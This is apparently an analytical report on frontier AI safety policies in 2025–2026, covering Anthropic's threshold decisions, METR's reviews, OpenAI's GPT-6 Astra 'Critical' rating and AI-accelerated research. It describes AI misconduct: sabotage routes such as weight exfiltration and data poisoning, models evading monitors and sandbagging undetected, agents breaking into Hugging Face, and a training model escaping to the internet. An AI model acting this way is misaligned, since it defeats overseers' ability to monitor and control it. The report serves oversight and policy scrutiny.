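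Anthropic compared this with its caution over Claude Opus 4, and the comparison is fair in substance. To rule out the threshold, the policy still required a model to be "sufficiently far below" it, and a model whose margin is unclear does not meet that requirement. Anthropic applied both parts of the higher standard to Opus 4.6, ASL-3 security and the written case, which is all the rule-out rule requires, regardless of what Anthropic called its finding.

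Anthropic was less candid in its label than in 2025, though, when it said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. For Opus 4.6, it announced a determination that the model "does not cross" AI R&D-4, then explained at length why it was hard to be sure. "Not ruled out" would have described the evidence better.

Opus 4.5 is the harder case because Anthropic did not write a full report on it, even though its tests had already stopped ruling the threshold out. Anthropic had written one for Opus 4, and "strongly" believed that it could make at least as good an argument for Opus 4.5, because a preliminary audit had found less misaligned behaviour. It may well be right, but confidence that it could write a safety case is much weaker support than a written one that others can check for mistakes. So for this model, Anthropic relied on the staff survey to avoid the requirement.

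For later models, the promise replaces the rule-out rule with a simpler requirement that Anthropic write the report whether or not the model is near the threshold. The company therefore gains nothing from testing badly or interpreting a survey generously. It had made a similar change to the ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company now requires them for every model roughly as capable as Opus 4 or more capable, and saves its expensive weapons trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2.

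This approach is practical only when the higher standard is easy to meet or already in place. It would be much harder at AI R&D-5, where the standard includes security against states. Anthropic would still need good tests there, but it has less reason to build them if test results at the threshold below don't affect its decisions.

### Doubt about state weapons programmes

The weapons threshold for ASL-4, which Anthropic called CBRN-4, became harder to rule out at the same time. A model crosses it by making a second-tier state weapons programme as sophisticated as a first-tier one. Opus 4.6 was the first model to score above the rule-out line on all six computational biology tasks, and it beat human experts on a separate test in that field. Anthropic wrote that it still had "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about the rule-out, partly because it has limited access to information about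 the relevant states.

Despite this doubt, Anthropic kept the model under ASL-3 and promised to invest in better tests and safeguards. Cost probably explains the difference, since the ASL-4 safeguards would have been very expensive, as GovAI pointed out. But the policy set the same test for both thresholds and made no exception for expensive safeguards.

Anthropic did have better evidence here than a survey. In one trial, people with PhDs wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and Anthropic counted the critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol useless. Participants using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6 failures out of a possible 18. Those using Opus 4.5 had averaged slightly fewer, but they had four days.

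Anthropic changed the threshold for this trial between the two models. For Opus 4.5, it had said in advance that an average below 4.5 failures, or a score more than twice that of people using only the internet, would be an important sign of increasing capability. Opus 4.5 nearly met the second criterion, with a score 1.97 times that of the internet-only group. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the failure criterion to 1.8 and did not mention the twofold criterion when it described the threshold. Anthropic said that, after further analysis and discussions with experts, it believed the new threshold better represented the difficulties people face in a real laboratory.

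The change did not affect the finding for Opus 4.6, which was on the safe side of both lines. Anthropic had also warned in November that the original lines were "highly conservative" and that it might update them. But participants' average number of failures had fallen from 9.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 5.8 with Opus 4.5, so a later model could easily have crossed the old line but not the new one.

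### What METR found

If a written case replaces a capability test, someone has to check whether the case is sound. METR did this three times between October 2025 and May 2026.

The first report it reviewed was a pilot covering Opus 4 and an updated version, Opus 4.1. Anthropic had identified nine ways in which a model might sabotage the organisation using it so as to make a later catastrophe more likely. A model could put hidden flaws in computer code, for example, or poison the training data of its successors, or copy its own weights to an outside computer. Anthropic made three general claims against all nine:

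1. Opus 4 is unreliable at long and complex tasks.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks or otherwise cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The first two are inability arguments, so Anthropic still has to measure what its models can do even if it writes the report. These arguments also become harder to make with each model. By February, Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

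METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from both models was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without needing to write it out, so Anthropic's tests might miss it. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems. The published version listed three, partly because Anthropic had revised its report to fix some of them.

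In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognises a test, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment, so there could be more. METR was more confident because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

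#### The May review

METR's third review was the most critical. It covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, where Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) concluded in May: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Most of the objections concern the staff survey. Anthropic had shown METR the questions, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 participants had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. The question could therefore hardly have shown that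 the staff were confident the model was safe, although it could have shown that they thought it was dangerous.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Participants first read that Anthropic would use the survey to rule ASL-4 in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers suggested a higher risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but METR had only received summaries of the conversations. METR also doubted, based on its own trials with software developers, that people can judge well how much AI affects their work.

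One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 participants thought the chance was below 50 percent, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say.

METR's broadest objection was that Anthropic had ruled out full automation of AI research, which was the wrong thing to rule out. AI progress could still speed up enormously if models ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the direction of the research. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

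METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

Anthropic's reply, as METR reports it, was limited. METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey, and published an updated review that drops the complaints about the miscounted answer but keeps the other objections. Anthropic had also privately given METR extra evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this evidence meaningful but not sufficient.

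The review was more independent than most outside scrutiny of AI companies, but Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. It did not, and it redacted nothing. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic replaced the policy that had required the report. Under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its models every three to six months, along with a "roadmap" of safety goals. The new policy keeps the rule-out wording mainly in its recommendations for the whole industry.

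The first Risk Report shows how the new policy handles doubt about automated research. Anthropic wrote that if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 lacked the dangerous ability, its Risk Reports would "need to be made more comprehensive". Under the old policy, that doubt would have triggered the higher standard. The practical difference is small at AI R&D-4, where the part of the higher standard still missing was a report, but much larger at the other thresholds.

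Anthropic had also raised the threshold. For its industry recommendations, it replaced the entry-level researcher with "large, top-tier teams of human researchers", and a model would meet the new threshold by fully automating or dramatically accelerating their work in a sensitive field. At the start of February, Opus 4.6 had been in a grey zone with an unclear margin. By the end of the month, Anthropic's summary described the same model as "far from" able to automate the research that mattered, with the same survey as its main evidence. Both statements can be true because the second threshold is higher. But the survey had covered only replacing a junior researcher, and Anthropic had no comparable evidence about accelerating a top team.

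The most controversial change was to the promise to pause. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, said that version 3.0 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. After readers raised questions, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, on 2 April, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This does not restore the promise, since any company is free to pause.

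Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later replied to Calvin. thezvi, who published the exchange, summarises Amodei's defence of the rewrite as a need for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can do far more to raise standards across the industry if it stays at the frontier, which it could not do if it paused alone. As evidence that the company still makes real sacrifices, he said that it had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought the delay had probably erased much of Anthropic's lead of several months.

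This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold a model back when no rule requires it to. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do if it might lose its place at the frontier by waiting, which is when the old promise mattered most. Outsiders could also have held Anthropic to the promise, but they can only hope it uses its discretion well.

The tests gave Anthropic a reason to change something, because a policy that depends on ruling capabilities out doesn't work well once the only evidence left is the opinion of 16 colleagues. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi responded to the survey with "Yikes" and wrote that Anthropic's system for making these decisions had broken down, but that every other company's was worse. In the second part of that review, thezvi agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 but doubted that the process would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

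But broken tests are a better reason to change the thresholds or the tests than to give up the default. Anthropic had just shown, with its reports on sabotage, that it could keep a cautious default without settling whether a model had crossed the threshold. Where the higher standard was too expensive to apply as a precaution, it could have said so for each threshold separately. One clear advantage of the new policy is that Anthropic discloses much more in the Risk Reports than it used to. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but later said he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it didn't have to.

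### Redrawing the weapons threshold

In version 3.1 of the new policy, Anthropic specified that its threshold on the pace of AI progress meant a doubling of overall progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. (The median participant in the Opus 4.6 survey thought the model had already doubled their productivity.) In version 3.2, on 29 April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power over the choice of outside reviewers.

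Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which had replaced CBRN-4. In February, Anthropic had described the danger as moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert backing, making weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. When thezvi looked at the wording in August, it had narrowed to whether a model could "substitute for the scarce human expertise" involved. He thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring every other route to such a weapon.

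Two weeks after the change, on 9 June, Anthropic published its system card for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. In February, it had cleared Opus 4.6 partly because the model could not yet give "already well-resourced actors" such help in making these weapons. Applying the February reasoning to Mythos 5 might therefore have led to a different conclusion, although the two statements may not refer to exactly the same kind of help.

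Anthropic said it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern". This is plausible. The company had admitted since November that it did not understand this danger well, and the February report called it "inherently uncertain", so the definition was likely to change as Anthropic learned more. A developer also studies a threshold most closely when a model is approaching it, so even honest revisions would tend to come shortly before a decision that depends on them.

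The objection holds even if the developer has a good reason for each change, because a line can't commit a developer who redraws it whenever a model comes near. Anthropic had narrowed its security standard eight days before Opus 4 became subject to it, and it had moved the line in its virology trial as models improved. thezvi now expects any leading lab to change a threshold that a model crosses in an apparently harmless way, and to act on an obvious danger that technically falls below the threshold. He therefore takes such policies "seriously" but no longer "literally".

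Developers could answer much of this objection without freezing their definitions. When a threshold changes shortly before a release, the developer could assess the new model against both the old and new wording and publish both results. If the model is below both thresholds, the timing of the change doesn't matter. If it is below only the new one, readers can see that the decision depends on the revision and judge the reasons for it.

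## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's "Critical" level, August–November 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI could not tell whether Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical", the top level in its Preparedness Framework. In most earlier cases, this kind of uncertainty affected how a company could release a model, but at the "Critical" level it can also delay the research.

### What "Critical" requires

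OpenAI can wait until release to put most safeguards against misuse of a "High" model in place, but it must have safeguards for a "Critical" model during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

In cybersecurity, a model is "Critical" if it can do either of two things:

- Without human intervention, it finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them, at all levels of severity. Attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about are called zero-day exploits.
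- Given only a general goal, it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

The framework's examples of what could follow include attacks on military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure. A model could attack OpenAI's infrastructure during a test, long before release. In a similar incident in July that did not involve Astra, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

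The framework lists the security controls for "High" models in detail. For "Critical" models, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought that the "Critical" thresholds in the original version were probably too high. The higher the threshold, the riskier it is to wait for proof, because a model could do a lot of damage without quite meeting the definition.

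### From doubt to a finding in 25 days

On 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter new security rules. The rules covered isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the weights. OpenAI published no scores, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that the assessment was preliminary.

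OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first. Monitoring a model's work took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work itself. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

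OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The pause lasted two weeks and was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so doubt about Astra did not cause all of the delay.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it named Astra its first "Critical" model and published some evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it made a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated "High". During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

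In expert-led assessments, Astra also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a well-defended browser opened a file. It combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

The rollout began on 3 September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the launch version would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but not with creating exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to other defenders through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

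| Date | OpenAI's decision | Evidence made public at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out "Critical", and paused work that did not meet the new rules | A statement that preliminary results were strong |
| 18 August | It kept the largest training run on hold | Details of the safeguards and their cost, but no capability scores |
| 28 August | It restarted that run | None until 1 September |
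| 1 September | It found that Astra was "Critical" | Exploit tests, expert-led assessments and some safeguard tests |
| 3 September | It began the rollout | A system card |

The evidence from 1 September is strong but doesn't quite match the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems. The published examples concern browser software and one operating system. Experts led some of the assessments, and OpenAI didn't explain how much those experts helped the model. OpenAI also described the threshold more loosely than the framework does, as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step".

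OpenAI may have had further evidence that would be dangerous to publish. In any case, its loose reading put Astra under the stricter standard, which is a safer mistake than applying the weaker one.

### Did the rule-out rule work?

OpenAI acted within a day of concluding that it could not rule the capability out. If its policy had required new safeguards only after the capability was confirmed, it could have continued all its work on Astra under the old controls for another 25 days. The model turned out to have the capability, which makes this the clearest case so far of a precaution that was needed. Google later cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Anthropic never published a conclusion about Opus 4.

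OpenAI could settle the question quickly because hacking is relatively easy to test. Testers can safely run an exploit on their own computers and see whether it works. A developer that pauses research because of doubt about a model's biological capabilities should expect a much longer wait.

OpenAI was less prepared this time than for its first "High" rating in biology, when it already had safeguards running on an earlier model. It defined many of the security requirements after the doubt arose, which delayed its own researchers.

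It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its framework. The framework requires a halt to development of "Critical" models, and OpenAI continued some work on Astra throughout August. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be "Critical", and that it had put new safeguards in place by the time it did. This seems fair, because the framework requires extra safeguards but not a complete halt for a model that is only forecast to reach that level.

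But outsiders had no published standard for "Critical" safeguards to compare OpenAI's with. OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged that it had met them within a few weeks. It promised on 18 August to revise the framework, but when it announced its finding on 1 September, it used the existing definition and mentioned no completed revision. It had also restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before telling the public that Astra was "Critical".

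#### How good were the safeguards?

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's hacking skills and its ability to act autonomously. Staff could not use the model widely until it had passed alignment tests and completed a period of restricted use. In February, OpenAI had left out the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, saying it had no evidence of such autonomy.

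Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had separate classifiers to catch some of the requests that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which models had a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none.

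On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its tests did not show the model was reliable elsewhere. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. If a later model scores badly, OpenAI will therefore have more trouble showing that the model lacks the ability. The result doesn't weaken the finding that Astra is "Critical", which depends on what the model succeeded in doing.

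### Who checks OpenAI's findings?

On 7 August, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. The British institute tested it before release, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had also submitted it to the American government's confidential review. But OpenAI presented the "Critical" finding as the result of its own investigation, and its announcement named no outside body that had confirmed it.

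The framework doesn't require such confirmation. OpenAI seeks outside tests of a model's capabilities if it decides that deeper testing is warranted and if testers are available. Its Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for their opinion, but doesn't have to.

Self-certification is a smaller problem when a company finds its own model dangerous. That finding causes delays and costs the company money, so it has little reason to invent one. Outsiders have more reason to worry when the company clears a model, because it benefits from that judgement.

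#### The case of AI self-improvement

The criticism is strongest for AI self-improvement, where a model speeds up the research that produces its successors. Under the framework, a model can reach "Critical" either by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

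Critics argue that neither criterion can be measured as written. The framework names no test for a superhuman research scientist. It gives an example of a generational improvement (the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3) but no way to measure one. The second criterion would also apply very late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could make as much progress as would have taken 30 months at the 2024 rate before a model met the criterion.

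They also point out that GPT-5.5's system card listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. As a result, OpenAI alone judged whether a model had reached the self-improvement threshold, which nobody knew how to measure.

One proposal would have an independent body make the decision, using METR's estimate of the length of task that a model can complete half the time. OpenAI would halt development when that length reached two months of a skilled person's work. This threshold is much more concrete than the present wording, but the tests would be expensive because someone would have to design many tasks of that length and measure how long people take to do them.

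The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, that researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The threshold depends on how much faster research is going, which these usage figures don't measure. An outside evaluator would need access to OpenAI's internal records to measure it.

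#### Four outside assessors

OpenAI offered something close to a reply on 16 November, when it signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards. Depending on the task, they can get access to unreleased models, source code and training data, and can interview staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California had just sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

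Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. Transluce has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

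The terms give the assessors some independence. For example, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The assessments provide valuable scrutiny of how the models behave, but they only partly answer the criticism, because none of the four assessors is responsible for deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A second Transluce assessment, intended for early 2027, might answer it more fully, since it would cover how test results affect decisions to release models.

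### Proof before further progress

With Astra, OpenAI looked for a dangerous capability and then strengthened its safeguards. In the autumn it moved toward an approach in which developers would have to show that they could continue safely before continuing.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

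The same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A capability rating alone would not explain this decision, since OpenAI had just released a "Critical" model and already had safeguards for that level.

#### Reviews at each stage

On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards for three stages of a model's life:

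1. During research, it contains the model in isolated environments. Training takes place without a connection to the live internet, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).
2. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. Staff may give the model access to the internet, company code and internal systems at this stage, so isolation protects less.
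3. After release, it has to guard against both misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI now uses a safety-case process and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this will slow releases. It also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The extra caution was justified. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It had restarted its largest run 23 days before the incident, on the grounds that new security requirements were in place. OpenAI had therefore been too optimistic about its safeguards, at least for this part of its network. An outside check of the network before the restart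 might have found the flaw.

#### The November proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called in September for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise in machine intelligence. He also wanted international coordination to enforce commitments to formal safety standards, according to the summary in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. In a second essay, on 22 November, he urged developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold.

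In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Developers could adjust these limits as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each agreed level of capability. This demands more than the rule-out rule, because a developer would have to justify its safeguards before building the more capable model.

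OpenAI suggested using perplexity, along with other evaluations, to set the levels. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the model always gives the correct next piece a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

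A developer can measure its own model's perplexity precisely, without recruiting novices or surveying its staff, so a threshold based on perplexity would leave much less doubt about whether a model had crossed it. There would be more doubt about whether the threshold was in the right place, because predicting text well is only loosely related to being dangerous. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI published for its own models, because it calculated them with internal code.

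The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. This would be a demanding test for OpenAI, which found in September that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It would also be useful because monitoring is one of the main safeguards OpenAI now relies on during training.

OpenAI says it already conducts the stage reviews, but the shared limits are only a proposal. It left open how they would be enforced and what part governments would play. It also asked other leading developers to join it in pledging never to build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control, Anews reported. Common standards would also help OpenAI commercially. It had paused its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar precautions, and it did not want to be the only developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic had decided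 to delay training its next models by six weeks.

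## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, August–November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a document for prospective shareholders that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning how fast its models improve with the help of earlier models. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It had not found that any particular model was dangerous.

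Here Anthropic could act before it had a model to test, whereas companies in the earlier cases had to decide whether an existing model had reached a threshold. Anthropic had good reason to want to act early, because proof that research has sped up comes months after the research itself.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop. If its models can do a large share of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work on the one after it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the usual name for this loop.)

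Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the threshold under the current policy. A single model could meet it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet it through the overall pace of progress, on four conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve as much in one year as they would in two years at the baseline pace.
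2. The baseline takes account of the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research, and of the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.
3. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
4. The trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues.

Since version 3.1 of the policy, doubling researchers' productivity has not been enough to meet the threshold, and it can be very different from doubling the pace of progress. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which staff spend 50 writing code and analysing results and 50 waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI makes the staff 12 times as productive, the project still takes about 54 days, so it moves only 1.85 times as fast.

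Anthropic's staff have reported gains of about this size. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model said that on average they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that figure. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

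A threshold based on pace also partly addresses METR's (2026) complaint that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation in its February Risk Report.

The word "expect" lets Anthropic act earlier, but the threshold still doesn't require Anthropic to rule out a doubling of its pace. It is met only if Anthropic observes a doubling or expects one, and most people would say they expect something only if they think it more likely than not. So Anthropic could think there was a 40 percent chance that its pace had already doubled and still report that it was below the threshold.

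### Why the evidence comes late

Anthropic measures the pace by combining its models' scores on many benchmarks into a single index, the AECI, which is its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Anthropic then plots each model's AECI score against the model's date. The acceleration is the slope of the recent part of the trend divided by the slope of the earlier part. If scores had risen by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points a year since then, the acceleration would be 1.9.

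This takes a long time to show anything. Suppose Anthropic's research doubles in speed in January. The first model to benefit might finish training in May and get its score in June. One high score could come from a single good idea, so Anthropic would need two or three more models to be confident that the trend had changed. If that took until December, Anthropic would already have made almost as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace.

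People outside the company wait even longer, because Anthropic doesn't release all its models. The Indian Express describes three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the estimate rose to about 1.9 when METR added the unreleased models. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks the acceleration is visible only in data that includes these models.

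Anthropic can shorten the wait with leading indicators, measurements that should change before benchmark scores do. Its August Risk Report relied on some of these, and METR disagreed with how Anthropic described the result.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its products and systems, and that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

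Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because models had saturated its best tests of research tasks.

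METR also read a private version of the report, which was less reassuring. According to passages quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

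In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. These views are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed it.

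The public report was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and its conclusion about the threshold was probably right. But nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2 percent. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2, which would be very precise for this subject, there would be about a 44 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower the chance to perhaps 30 percent, but that is still far too high to rule out that the threshold had been reached.

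Anthropic could have published the sentence about plausibly exceeding 2 without revealing any research secrets. By leaving it out, the company presented an unclear result as fairly clear. It had done something similar with Opus 4.6 in February.

The omission did not break the policy, which does not require Anthropic to act when it has plausibly met the threshold. But the omission kept the public from learning of the doubt until November, when Anthropic was about to announce that it had met the threshold.

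### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation. Four of its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, some part-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

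| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How much faster have Anthropic's benchmark scores risen since October 2025? | 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8× |
| What do other ways of analysing the data give? | 1.1× to 2.9× |
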